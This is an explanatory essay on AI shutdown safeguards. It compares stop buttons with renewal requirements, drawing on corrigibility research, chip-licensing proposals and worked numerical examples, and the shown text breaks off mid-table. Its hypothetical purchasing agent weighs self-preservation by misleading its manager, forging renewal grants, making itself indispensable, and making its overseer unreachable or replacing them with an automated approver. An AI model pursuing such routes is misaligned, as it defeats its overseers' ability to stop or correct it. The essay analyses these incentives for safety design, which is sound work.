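# Why requiring continual renewal shifts rather than removes an AI agent's incentive to avoid shutdown

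## The shutdown problem and the idea of requiring renewal

A renewal requirement is a proposed safeguard for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agent stops at the end of each term unless a human grants it another. Under the more familiar safeguard, the agent runs until a human presses a stop button, and a capable agent may have a reason to interfere with that button. At first sight, a renewal requirement looks as though it might remove that reason.

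An AI agent that does the purchasing for a furniture maker could have either a stop button or a renewal requirement. With a stop button, the agent runs until the operations manager presses it. With a renewal requirement, the agent stops on Friday unless the manager extends it for another week. In an ordinary month, the agent keeps buying timber either way. But if the manager does nothing, whether because of illness, distraction or a false report that all is well, the agent with the stop button keeps running and the one that needs renewal stops.

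Most thinking about how to control machines has started from the off switch. In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quote this remark in *The Off-Switch Game*, then ask how difficult that would be. Legislators have also focused on the off switch. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt machines, Perez (2026) cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, and the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026.

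### Why most goals favour running

A *goal-directed agent* is a system whose choices an observer can predict by treating it as if it ranks outcomes and pursues the ones it ranks higher. The definition applies whether or not the system has an inner life. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) suggests that readers who dislike talk of machines "wanting" things substitute "acts like it wants", as when the game-playing program MuZero acts like it wants to checkmate its opponent.

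Theorists usually model such an agent as maximizing *expected utility*. They assign each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An action's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the purchasing agent's utility is the number of orders it fills this quarter, which will be 1,000 if it runs to the end and 400 if the manager stops it tomorrow. If the agent estimates a 10 per cent chance of being stopped, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 400 = 940. If it could reduce that chance to 2 per cent by redirecting the stop command to a mailbox that nobody reads, its expected utility would be 0.98 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 400 = 988. The agent would therefore benefit from redirecting the command as long as doing so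 lost it fewer than 48 orders.

Those 48 orders measure an *incentive*, which is a reason, given the agent's goals and beliefs, to take an action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure incentives the same way, as the difference in value between one option and the next best. The calculation assigns no value to survival itself. An agent has this incentive if it can serve its goal better by running, although some commentators have argued that an AI would resist shutdown only if somebody had programmed it to preserve itself.

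An agent that has an incentive to avoid shutdown may not act on it. The purchasing agent might not know that a stop command exists, might lack access to the mail settings, or might not choose by anything resembling this calculation. Conitzer (2026) points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that the goal written into a language model's prompt is only one of the things that shape its output, so it can be a mistake to treat the model as straightforwardly pursuing that goal. The argument shows what incentives a system has if it pursues its goal well, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular system acts on them.

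The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known early form with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008) wrote that without special precautions, the robot "will resist being turned off". Omohundro (2016) summarized the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro picked chess because it seems harmless, and the reasoning does not require a hostile or even an ambitious goal.

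Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, used an errand as his example instead of chess: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the passage Conitzer quotes from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, a machine sent for coffee can work out that it will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it acquires the subgoal of disabling the switch. Russell says the same of curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi, and expects AI systems to protect their own existence given "more or less *any* definite objective".

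Conitzer is right to stress the words "more or less", because there are exceptions. An agent whose goal is to turn itself off has no reason to guard its power supply. Omohundro dismisses such goals as "perverse" and irrelevant to most real systems. Conitzer would use them by giving an AI the primary goal of shutting down and putting the off button just out of its reach. An AI more capable than its makers expected would then reach the button and switch itself off. Neither view changes the furniture maker's position, because a company that pays for a purchasing agent gives it purchasing goals, which the agent achieves by running.

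### The shutdown problem

Thornley, developing earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues, defines the *shutdown problem* as the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A *shutdown button* here is any control that signals the agent to stop. The *overseer* is the person or body with the power to use it.

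All three clauses are necessary. An agent could satisfy the first by shutting down whenever the button is pressed, yet still be out of control because it prevents anyone from pressing it. The second clause rules this out, along with the opposite fault, in which an agent prefers shutdown to running and tries to alarm its overseer into pressing the button. The third clause excludes an agent that does nothing. Thornley observes that this matters in practice as well as logically, because if safe agents turn out to be useless, developers may choose to build useful ones that nobody can shut down.

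Present-day game programs are easy to shut down. Thornley notes that MuZero does not know people could shut it down and has no way to stop them, so whether it shuts down depends on the people alone. The difficulty begins with agents that understand their situation and can act on it. Thornley writes that they might, for example, disable the off switch, make promises or threats, copy themselves to other servers, or block access to their power source.

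A related term, *corrigible*, describes an agent that tolerates or assists its overseers' attempts to correct or stop it. Beyond the three clauses, Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to let people modify it, repair a broken shutdown button, and preserve these traits in any successor it builds.

Thornley's list covers much more than the button, and the worry was that broad from early on. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose makers have surrounded it with explosives, with someone ready to detonate them at the first hint of defection. Armstrong wrote that this does not prevent defection. The AI must only take control of "the explosives, the detonators or the human" first, which would be a slight extra difficulty for a vastly intelligent AI. Armstrong's remedy, utility indifference, was to adjust the AI's utility so that it expects the same value whether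 or not the explosives go off.

The example separates three things that the word "button" covers: the device that stops the agent, the trigger that activates the device, and the person who decides to use it. For the purchasing agent, these are the server's power supply, the stop command and the operations manager. Even if an engineer protects the command with tamper-proof hardware, the agent can still mislead the manager with a report. Russell's coffee robot, as he described it in Scientific American, similarly has a reason to act against anyone who might interfere with its errand. A redesign of the trigger must therefore also be judged by how it affects the agent's incentive to deceive or act against the person who decides.

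### What counts as renewal

Formal work on the shutdown problem focuses on shutdown buttons and has no settled vocabulary for renewal, so two terms need defining. A *renewal requirement* is a rule that the agent stops at the end of each term unless a human grants another. A *term* is the stretch of operation that one permission covers. It is usually a length of time, like the purchasing agent's week, but it can also be an amount of work. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international control of AI hardware, describes chips that are permitted a fixed number of arithmetic operations. Once they reach that limit, they halt or slow drastically and need an extension to continue.

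A term can end in one of three ways. In a *grant*, the overseer extends the agent's operation. In a *refusal*, the overseer decides not to extend it. In a *lapse*, the term runs out without a decision, perhaps because the overseer was on holiday or the request went to a spam folder. A refusal and a lapse both stop the agent, but only a refusal reflects a judgement about the agent. The *default* is what happens when nobody acts. Under a renewal requirement the agent stops by default, whereas with a shutdown button it keeps running.

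A fixed expiry looks similar to a renewal requirement, but nobody decides whether the agent continues. If the purchasing agent stops for good on Friday whatever anyone thinks of it, it has nothing to gain by influencing the manager's opinion. A dead man's switch, such as the pedal that a train driver must hold down, does involve a human, but it detects only that the driver is there. An attentive driver can still take the train the wrong way. Renewal requires a judgement that the agent ought to continue, though if a manager clicks "extend" every Friday without looking, the click shows only that the manager is there.

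Requiring approval for single actions also differs from requiring renewal. If a manager vetoes a timber order, the agent keeps running and can propose a cheaper one, whereas refusing renewal stops all of its purchasing at once, including orders nobody objected to.

### Dead-man switches and chip licences

Real proposals do not always fit these distinctions. Advocates of dead-man switches for AI suggest putting a mechanical timer in the power line of a cluster of AI processors, so that the power goes off unless an operator resets the timer, say once a week. This is effectively renewal if the operators must check the system before each reset and may decline. The switch is attractive because a system that had seized control of its own operations would lose power once the operators declined. However, it cuts power only to the hardware connected to it, so a copy of the model on other machines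 would keep running. Even people who favour the idea concede that a superintelligent system could get around it.

The more developed proposal comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It recommends "operating licenses" for the specialised processors in AI data centres. A security module on each chip would check for a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and would block the chip from working without one. The aim is to counter smuggling, since the issuer could stop renewing the licence of a chip acquired in breach of export controls. Some commercial hardware already has similar licences, but they would not withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough.

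In September 2026 the licence was still a proposal, and Axios repeated the caveat about hardening in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Congress has instead considered tracking chips. In December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the way was clear for the Chip Security Act to be included in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, which would help find the chips but not stop them. An earlier version of the text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), expressly does not direct the department to require a "kill switch".

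The industry has resisted anything stronger. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, argues that a built-in way to disable them would be a gift to hackers and a single point of failure. CNAS had argued that licensing needs no secret back door. That answers the objection about secrecy but not the one about security, since anyone who stole or forged the licensing key could decide which chips run.

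### Why renewal looks promising

The case for renewal begins with the ways people can fail to use a stop button. Somebody has to notice the danger, have access to the button, and press it in time. Perez recounts an accident at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, when a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. The danger was visible and anyone present had the authority to press the marked stop button within reach, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later.

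Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that the analysis retained. A collection of harms will include few cases where an early stop prevented harm, so the figure exaggerates how often stopping fails in general. The reasons for failure are more informative than the figure. Where a stop had been possible, either the legal authority to order it or the technical capacity to carry it out was missing, and for agentic systems it was mostly the capacity. A renewal requirement obliges the developer to build that capacity in advance, because the agent has to stop whenever its term ends without renewal.

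The reversed default also helps when somebody might interfere with the signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which describes a design for chips that enforce rules on their own use, treats an expiring licence as the only reliable remote off switch. A chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block an order to stop, but blocking renewal messages would only make the chip stop sooner.

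Together, these points make required renewal an appealing safeguard. The purchasing agent stops on Friday without anyone having to act, even if the manager has fallen ill, has failed to notice that anything is wrong, or has lost the connection to the server.

The chip proposals guard against the chip's owner, since the chip itself has no stake in its licence. They don't address a system with goals that depend on its own renewal. The purchasing agent, for example, still has orders to fill next week and can fill them only if the manager approves. Does requiring that approval change the agent's goals, or does it only add a step the agent must complete to achieve them?

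## Why the incentive argument carries over from the button to the renewal decision

Requiring the manager's approval does not change the purchasing agent's goals. The agent still ranks a week with more filled orders above a week with fewer. Whether it runs next week now depends on the manager granting renewal instead of on the manager not pressing a button, so an agent with a reason to prevent the button press has the same kind of reason to get the manager to grant renewal.

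The argument has four premises:

1. The agent ranks what it can achieve by running past the next expiry above what follows if it stops.
2. It believes that its actions can change the chance of a grant.
3. It chooses by expected utility.
4. Nothing else it values outweighs the gain.

The agent therefore has an incentive to raise the chance of a grant. None of the premises involves a button. Replacing "a grant" with "the manager leaving the button alone" in premise 2, and changing premise 1 to match, gives the familiar argument about off switches. Premise 1 is also easy to satisfy. The purchasing agent satisfies it as long as there will be orders to fill after Friday, though an agent that cared only about the current term would not.

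*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves a general test that supports the substitution. The paper represents a decision problem as a diagram in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first affects the second. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if it can gain utility by steering that variable. Such an incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the agent's utility. In the paper's example, a system recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system can have a reason to change the opinions.

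Whether the manager is deciding about a button or a renewal, the path runs from what the purchasing agent does this week, through the manager's decision, to the orders the agent fills next week. A designer could cut this path at either of two arrows in the diagram. If the first is cut, the agent cannot affect the decision and premise 2 fails; if the second is cut, the decision makes no difference to the agent's utility and premise 1 fails. In their example, Everitt and colleagues cut the second arrow by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so changing those opinions brings no extra reward.

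In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) proposes something close to renewal by review for personal AI agents that keep one memory and one email account for months. They would be managed somewhat as a firm manages staff, with performance reviews, promotions and a record of tenure. The scheme is meant to make an agent value its continued position enough to work to keep it. Su concedes that this also gives the agent more to lose from termination, and that a capable agent could learn to protect its position. Su's precautions include giving new agents little authority, keeping resets easy, and checking results through several channels that do not rely on the agent's own reports. Using several channels addresses premise 2 by making the review harder to sway.

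### The three-step model

The best-known formal version of the argument is in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which uses a model with three steps. First, the agent takes an action. Next, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, which can be to shut down. The first action can change the probability of a press, and the agent picks the one with the highest expected utility.

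The agent scores the outcome by its ordinary goal if nobody presses the button, and by a separate function that rewards shutting down if somebody does. Because of that reward, the agent in this model always obeys the button. The model therefore isolates the question of whether an agent that will shut down when told to still has a reason to stop people from pressing the button.

Soares and colleagues wrote about a button and did not discuss renewal, so applying their proof to renewal extends their work, but only the labels need to change. In the proof, the button is just an observation whose probability the agent can affect and which determines which of two payoffs the agent receives. "Not pressed" can become "granted", and "pressed" can become "not granted", which covers both refusals and lapses. Unlike the button, a renewal requirement may involve a timer that stops the agent without its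 cooperation, but the proof still holds because stopping contributes a fixed payoff however it happens.

Let V be the value to the agent of running, S the value of stopping, and q the chance of a grant if the agent leaves the decision alone. Suppose it could instead do something that raises the chance of a grant by δ but reduces the value of running by χ. The two options have these expected utilities:

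- leaving the decision alone: qV + (1 − q)S
- influencing it: (q + δ)(V − χ) + (1 − q − δ)S

Subtracting the first from the second leaves δ(V − χ − S) − qχ. Influence therefore pays when

δ(V − χ − S) > qχ.

The left side is the extra chance of running, multiplied by how much better running is than stopping once the agent has made the sacrifice. The right side is the sacrifice in the cases where the manager would have renewed anyway, when it gains the agent nothing.

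Suppose the purchasing agent expects to fill 100 orders next week if it runs and none if it stops, and the manager is 60 per cent likely to renew. The agent could spend Thursday on a report that plays down a run of late deliveries, which would raise the chance of renewal to 80 per cent. But it would then skip some preparation and fill 10 fewer orders next week if renewed. In symbols, V = 100, S = 0, q = 0.6, δ = 0.2 and χ = 10. The agent can expect to fill 0.8 × 90 = 72 orders if it writes the report and 0.6 × 100 = 60 if it leaves the decision alone, so it does better by writing the report.

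If the manager has a stop button and is 60 per cent likely to leave it alone, the figures are again 60 and 72. The incentive is the same under both rules when the probabilities and payoffs match. They may not always match, because the two rules may well give the manager different habits, and so different values of q, and some actions benefit the agent under only one of the rules.

By Theorem 1 in the paper, the agent prefers any costly action that makes a press less likely whenever S is below a threshold for that action. Rearranging the inequality gives a threshold of V − χ − qχ/δ, which is 60 in the example. An agent that valued stopping at more than 60 would not choose the misleading report.

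Making stopping more attractive could remedy this, but it can also create the opposite problem. Theorem 2 shows that if S is too high, the agent prefers actions that make a press more likely, even at a loss. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press the button. Under a renewal requirement, the purchasing agent might order a lorry-load of the wrong timber so that the manager refuses to renew the agent. Suppose this lowers the chance of a grant from 60 to 40 per cent and again loses 10 orders if the agent does run. The best choice then depends on S as follows.

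| Value of stopping (S) | Raise the chance of a grant | Leave the decision alone | Lower the chance of a grant | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 60 | 36 | Raise it |
| 80 | 88 | 92 | 84 | Leave it alone |
| 140 | 100 | 116 | 120 | Lower it |

The agent leaves the manager alone only when S lies between 60 and 120. The width of that range comes entirely from the orders the agent loses by influencing the manager. If either action lost it 1 order instead of 10, the range would shrink to between 96 and 102. Soares and colleagues note that the less an agent loses by manipulating people, the closer the value of stopping has to be to the value of running. A more capable agent would presumably find ways to influence people while losing less. The range also shifts as the agent's prospects change, so an S that suits an ordinary week is too low once a large contract arrives. Utility indifference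 is an attempt to keep the two values equal automatically.

Conitzer proposes giving an AI the primary goal of shutting down, which deliberately puts S above V. This carries the risk described in Theorem 2. Conitzer acknowledges a version of that risk, in which the AI makes major changes to the world to ensure that its shutdown succeeds.

### Agents that cannot sway the decision

Premise 2 fails for an agent that does not know about the decision or cannot affect it. Clark argues in *The Veto Variable* (2026) that the possibility of human override lowers the expected success of almost any goal that an agent treats as settled. But Clark calls this an incentive only if the agent has an action that would make an override less likely and is worth taking. Otherwise, the override is merely "a regret". Sienicki and Sienicki likewise hold in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that a preference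 for continuing does not establish resistance to shutdown, because the system must also be able to affect the interruption.

One way to remove premise 2 is to make the agent unable to learn that people might shut it down. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) lists this among the known approaches, since such an agent will not resist. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong treated the off switch as an interruption that forces an agent to change what it is doing. They showed that, with limits on how often interruptions occur, some learning methods arrive at the same behaviour as they would have without interruptions, so the agent does not learn to avoid them.

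Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that this approach works only if the agent's picture of the world leaves out both itself and the shutdown signal. That condition is reasonable for a program that plays a board game, but not for an agent that reads company email. A renewal requirement is also harder to hide than a button, because terms end on a schedule that the agent needs to know in order to plan. The purchasing agent has to know that its term ends on Friday to avoid starting negotiations that nobody will finish.

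The manager could instead try to take away the agent's influence by ignoring its reports and deciding from delivery records that the warehouse keeps and the agent cannot edit. This is a sensible precaution against misleading reports, but it cannot remove premise 2 altogether, because the records still depend on what the agent buys. A review that the agent could not influence at all would have to ignore its conduct, which would defeat the purpose of the review. The review's design determines which conduct affects the result, and in the best case only good purchasing does.

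### What else the agent values

Philosophers have challenged premise 4 the most. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) objects that arguments about shutdown tend to consider one goal at a time. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and a step that serves one of them can damage the others. The fact that staying on helps the agent fill orders does not show that staying on serves everything the agent values, let alone that deceiving the manager does. A companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), gives the example that money would help almost anyone achieve their goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

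This is a good objection to any claim that all capable agents will manipulate their overseers. It doesn't undermine the four-premise argument, which already includes the condition, but anyone applying that argument to a particular agent has to defend premise 4 for that agent. Thorstad offers some evidence that current models have competing aims. When told to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o replied that it would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. However, an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model would do during a task, and a model that refuses to give everyone tumours might still mislead one manager, which is a much smaller harm.

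Clark gives a reason why even a benevolent goal might not be enough. The people who can override an AI are usually a tiny fraction of the people it affects. Suppose the purchasing agent's goal were the total welfare of the furniture maker's 500 employees, which its orders help to support. It would have no reason to harm the workforce, but deceiving the manager harms one person in 500, and a goal that adds up welfare gives that harm very little weight. On Clark's assumptions, the harm to the manager deters the agent only if the deception would gain it no more than 0.2 per cent (1/500) of the most its goal could attain.

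That threshold depends on a stipulated comparison between the goal's maximum and the population's total welfare. Clark says no evidence supports this stipulation, so the figure is only illustrative. Clark also names goals that the calculation doesn't cover. One kind treats people's autonomy as a limit that no gain can justify crossing. Another counts it as a loss to all 500 employees if no one can control the agent that serves them any longer. Premise 4 therefore depends on how the agent's concern for people affects its choices, as well as on whether it has any.

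Thorstad's second objection is about timing. A dog that wants to eat something it has found on a walk may still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once asked, because it respects the request and takes it as a sign that something is wrong. This objection has real force for a stop button, at least where people announce that they are about to press it. It has less force for a renewal requirement, because the purchasing agent can try to influence the manager's opinion from Monday to Thursday, when nobody has asked it to stop and the manager may not have thought about Friday's decision at all. The agent could make refusals rare this way and still honour every one it received. Only a broader preference against interfering with how the manager reaches a decision would rule this out.

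Some designers try to build that kind of priority in. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes an agent with five separate utilities in strict order. Deference to commands comes first, keeping the off switch accessible comes second, and the assigned task comes last. The weights ensure that no amount of success at the task can make up for a loss higher in the order. Premise 4 is therefore false by design for this agent, provided that the higher utilities cover the conduct in question. The second utility requires the agent not to change the probability that a shutdown would succeed. Persuading a manager that no shutdown is necessary doesn't change that probability, so one of the other utilities would have to rule out the persuasion.

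### Penalties for manipulation

A simpler way to attack premise 4 is to reduce the agent's utility whenever it manipulates anyone. Suppose the furniture maker's engineers subtract 15 for a misleading report. The report in the earlier example then yields 72 − 15 = 57, which is less than the 60 the agent gets by leaving the decision alone, so the agent no longer has an incentive to write it.

But a grant is still worth 100 orders to the agent, and the agent can still use every other way of making one more likely. It might keep the supplier contacts and price history in a form that only it can use, so that the manager cannot easily do without the agent. If this raised the chance of renewal by 10 percentage points and reduced the value of a grant by 2 orders, it would yield 0.7 × 98 = 68.6. The agent would prefer this to leaving the decision alone, and could do it without lying. Clark lists this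 kind of indispensability, alongside influence and removal, among the ways an agent might respond to the threat of override. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation in this position keeps its legal authority and physical access but finds it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

Soares and colleagues rejected penalties for this reason. They argued that a penalty for deception gives an agent an incentive to search for exotic ways of affecting people's beliefs that fall outside its definition of "deception". They thought running such a search was dangerous even if the agent's makers expected it to find nothing, because a successful search would harm them. They compared the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread instead of redesigning the heating coil.

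Hudson's small variant of the off-switch game shows the same substitution with a single extra route. An AI gains a payoff U if it finishes an action and nothing if a human stops it. It can ignore the human's request to stop and keep the full payoff, or unplug the off switch in advance, which reduces the payoff by an amount c that is smaller than U. If the AI can ignore requests, it does that and leaves the switch plugged in. If its makers force it to obey requests, it does best by unplugging the switch, because U − c is greater than zero. A renewal timer that the agent cannot override works like forced obedience. It stops the agent from running past Friday without permission, so the agent's best remaining route is to obtain the manager's permission.

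Soares and colleagues offered the case against penalties as a judgement about good design, not as a theorem. A broad enough penalty could outweigh the gain from every route a particular agent can find, and an agent of modest ability might find only the obvious ones. Penalties also have some value as one precaution among several. But they depend on the engineers having thought of more routes than the agent does, which becomes less likely as agents improve.

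### How strong the incentive is

The inequality gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, which depends on quantities that nobody has measured for a deployed agent. In the purchasing example, influence stops being worthwhile once it means giving up more than 25 orders, because 0.8 × 75 equals the 60 that the agent gets by leaving the manager alone. If the manager were already 99 per cent likely to renew, the agent would have almost nothing to gain. Everitt and colleagues say their test cannot compare the strength of different incentives, since it uses only the arrows in the diagram and no quantities. Clark accepts the same limit and grants that knowing an incentive's direction without its size is not enough to make a prediction.

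Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, warns that the word "incentivised" can blur the claim that an agent would benefit from having something with the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it, given the downsides, the chance of failure and the alternatives. Being a billionaire would help most people with their projects, but few people find it worth trying to become one. Gallow also calculated what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires, and found no better than even odds that it would make choices that promote its own survival. The purchasing agent differs because its makers chose its goal, and it must be running to achieve that goal, but the distinction still applies to renewal. Premise 1 alone implies that a grant would be useful to an agent, while showing that the agent has reason to pursue one requires all four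 premises and some actual numbers.

The argument also covers only one motive. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes agents that, during training, confuse steps that lead to a reward with the reward itself and come to value staying on for its own sake. Such an agent could resist a refusal to renew it even when it had no orders left to fill.

The closest evidence on whether real systems act on the incentive to secure renewal is slight. Su gave a language model 60 office tasks, such as finding a meeting time in several calendars, then repeated them with a warning in the prompt that its bonus and "continued employment" depended on demonstrating success. The model solved 90 per cent of the tasks without the warning and 87 per cent with it, a difference that chance could easily explain, and it claimed a success it had not achieved on one of the 60 tasks. Su attributes the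 result to the warning being only text. It did not change what the model could do or what would happen to it afterwards, so the experiment did not test a system whose next term really depended on the result.

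## What changes when the agent stops unless someone acts

The purchasing agent would fill more orders by running next week than by stopping, whichever rule the furniture maker adopts. But the rule affects which actions would keep it running. For example, a broken connection to the manager would help it keep running if the manager had to press a stop button, but would stop it on Friday if the manager had to renew it.

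### What the agent could influence

Whether the agent continues depends on the manager's judgement, the evidence behind it, such as delivery records, and the channel that carries the decision to the server. It also depends on the policy that sets who may decide and how long a permission lasts, and on the mechanism, such as a timer, that enforces the outcome. The agent could benefit from influencing any of these, though not always in the same way under both rules.

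| What the agent could influence | With a stop button, the agent benefits if | With a renewal requirement, the agent benefits if |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's judgement | the manager sees no reason to stop it | the manager sees a reason to extend it |
| The evidence | nothing in the records causes alarm | the records show work worth continuing |
| The channel | no stop command arrives | a grant arrives, genuine or not |
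| The rule on who decides, and for how long | fewer people can press the button | more people can grant renewal, or terms get longer |
| The enforcement mechanism | a stop command has no effect | the end of a term has no effect |

A manager who thinks well of the agent will leave a stop button alone and will also grant a renewal. As far as the manager's judgement and evidence are concerned, the two rules therefore differ mainly when the manager has no opinion. An agent that does poor work can benefit from going unnoticed under a stop button, but a renewal requirement brings it to the manager's attention once a term, giving the manager a regular chance to discover the poor work.

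The difference is largest for the channel, because blocking it can prevent a stop order from arriving but not a licence from expiring. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which each chip has thousands of small circuits, each with its own allowance of operations. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives, and falls with every operation. When it reaches zero, the circuit halts the part of the chip it controls.

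Such a channel is vulnerable to false messages instead of blocked ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists forged licences as a key risk, and Petrie points out that anyone who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the keys.

This remedy changes the rule on who decides, which can greatly affect the chance of renewal. Suppose three managers each had an independent 60 per cent chance of agreeing to renew the purchasing agent. The chance of renewal would be 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, if all three had to agree, but 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent, if any one of them could renew it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions the looser kind of rule as an option for chips, under which a licence from any one of several governments would be enough. An agent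 that could bring about the looser rule would gain more than from the misleading report in the earlier example, which raised the chance of renewal only to 80 per cent.

Disabling the enforcement mechanism would help the agent equally under both rules, since the agent would then keep running no matter what anyone decided. The mechanism could also be misused. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that malicious people, or even misaligned AI systems, could manipulate a remote shut-off to disable computing infrastructure.

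### An unreachable manager and a counterfeit grant

The earlier figures show how much the default matters. The purchasing agent places 100 orders if it runs next week and none if it stops. There is a 60 per cent chance that the manager lets it run, and the agent loses 10 orders if it influences the outcome in any way.

Suppose the agent could make the manager unreachable until after Friday, and nobody else could stop or renew it. With a stop button, no command would arrive and the agent would fill 90 orders, whereas under a renewal requirement its term would lapse and the agent would fill none.

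Suppose the agent could send the server a counterfeit grant that works nine times in ten, and that the agent stops if the counterfeit fails. With a renewal requirement, an agent that sends the counterfeit fills an average of 0.9 × 90 = 81 orders. With a stop button, the server doesn't need a grant to keep the agent running, so sending the counterfeit only means that the agent fills 10 fewer orders if it runs, for an average of 0.6 × 90 = 54.

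| Action | Expected orders with a stop button | Expected orders with a renewal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the decision alone | 60 | 60 |
| Write the misleading report | 72 | 72 |
| Make the manager unreachable | 90 | 0 |
| Send a counterfeit grant | 54 | 81 |

Making the manager unreachable is the agent's best option if it runs until the manager stops it, but its worst option if it stops unless the manager renews it. This is the strongest point in favour of requiring renewal. Incapacitating the manager is among the most dangerous things an agent might do to avoid shutdown, and under a renewal requirement even an agent with no concern for the manager has a reason to want the manager well and at work on Friday.

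The zero in the table, however, is correct only if the manager might have said yes and nobody else can decide. If the manager has already decided to refuse, the agent loses nothing from the manager's absence, because a lapse is no worse for it than a refusal. If the manager's absence passed the decision to a deputy who was 80 per cent likely to renew, making the manager unreachable would be worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, which is again better than leaving the decision alone.

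Security against forgery also has a limited effect on the incentive. If the server rejected one in three counterfeit grants, sending a counterfeit would be worth 60, no more than leaving the decision alone. Well-designed cryptography should reject far more of them. But the misleading report would still be worth 72, because it leads to a genuine grant that passes every check on the server.

### Replacing the person who consents

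An agent that needs renewal may not need any particular person to grant it. Armstrong's 2017 post *Corrigibility thoughts II: the robot operator* examines a version of this problem in which an AI has a motive to preserve the arrangement through which people correct it. The arrangement centres on a physical event, such as someone pressing a button in a room. If the definition of the arrangement covers the button but not the human operator, the AI has no reason to prefer the human to a robot that would behave in exactly the same way.

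Armstrong suggested that an AI might keep its human operator because replacing them with a robot might take a lot of resources, or because the operator might know something the AI wants to find out. But an AI that wanted to preserve the arrangement and knew how easily humans die might consider a robot the prudent choice. This reason is stronger when the agent needs renewal, because the agent would stop running if the only person who can renew it died.

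In the discussion below the post, a reader asked what was wrong with motivating an AI to maintain its own shutdown circuitry, since it would then gain nothing by influencing the human. The reply was that the AI would have a motive to kill the human, who might tamper with the circuitry, and that if the setup depended on a button press, "killing the human and getting an automated button presser will work". Requiring someone to press a button is close to requiring renewal. The exchange is short and proves nothing, but it includes a possibility that the table leaves out. An unreachable manager is of no use to the purchasing agent only as long as no substitute can supply the grant. With an automatic substitute that always approved, the agent would fill 90 orders, as it would if it silenced the manager under a stop button.

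The renewal requirement therefore turns an incentive to silence the overseer into an incentive to obtain the overseer's consent or a substitute for it. The easier a substitute is to obtain, the more serious the problem. One participant in the discussion suggested telling the AI that its operator is whoever created it. Another suggested defining the operator as whatever controls the input channel. Critics objected that an AI able to take over the channel would then become its own operator. The reply was that an AI doing what its present operator wants would not take over, because the operator does not want that. But this assumes the AI already defers to its operator, whereas the purchasing agent only wants to fill orders. Armstrong's other suggestion, to protect the operator physically and against manipulation, is more relevant to such an agent.

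### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that always obeys its button but tries to influence the people who press it. The agent runs a factory that can build petrol or electric cars. The people in this toy world start out preferring petrol cars, but after much deliberation they press the button, which is meant to stop petrol production. If the agent does not interfere, they press it at the end of the sixth time step.

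At each step the agent chooses one of five actions. It earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car before the press and −2 for each one afterwards. An electric car always earns 1.

| Action in one time step | Reward before the press | Reward after the press |
|---|---|---|
| Build 10 petrol cars | 20 | −20 |
| Build 9 petrol cars and lobby for an earlier press | 18 | −18 |
| Build 9 petrol cars and lobby for a later press | 18 | −18 |
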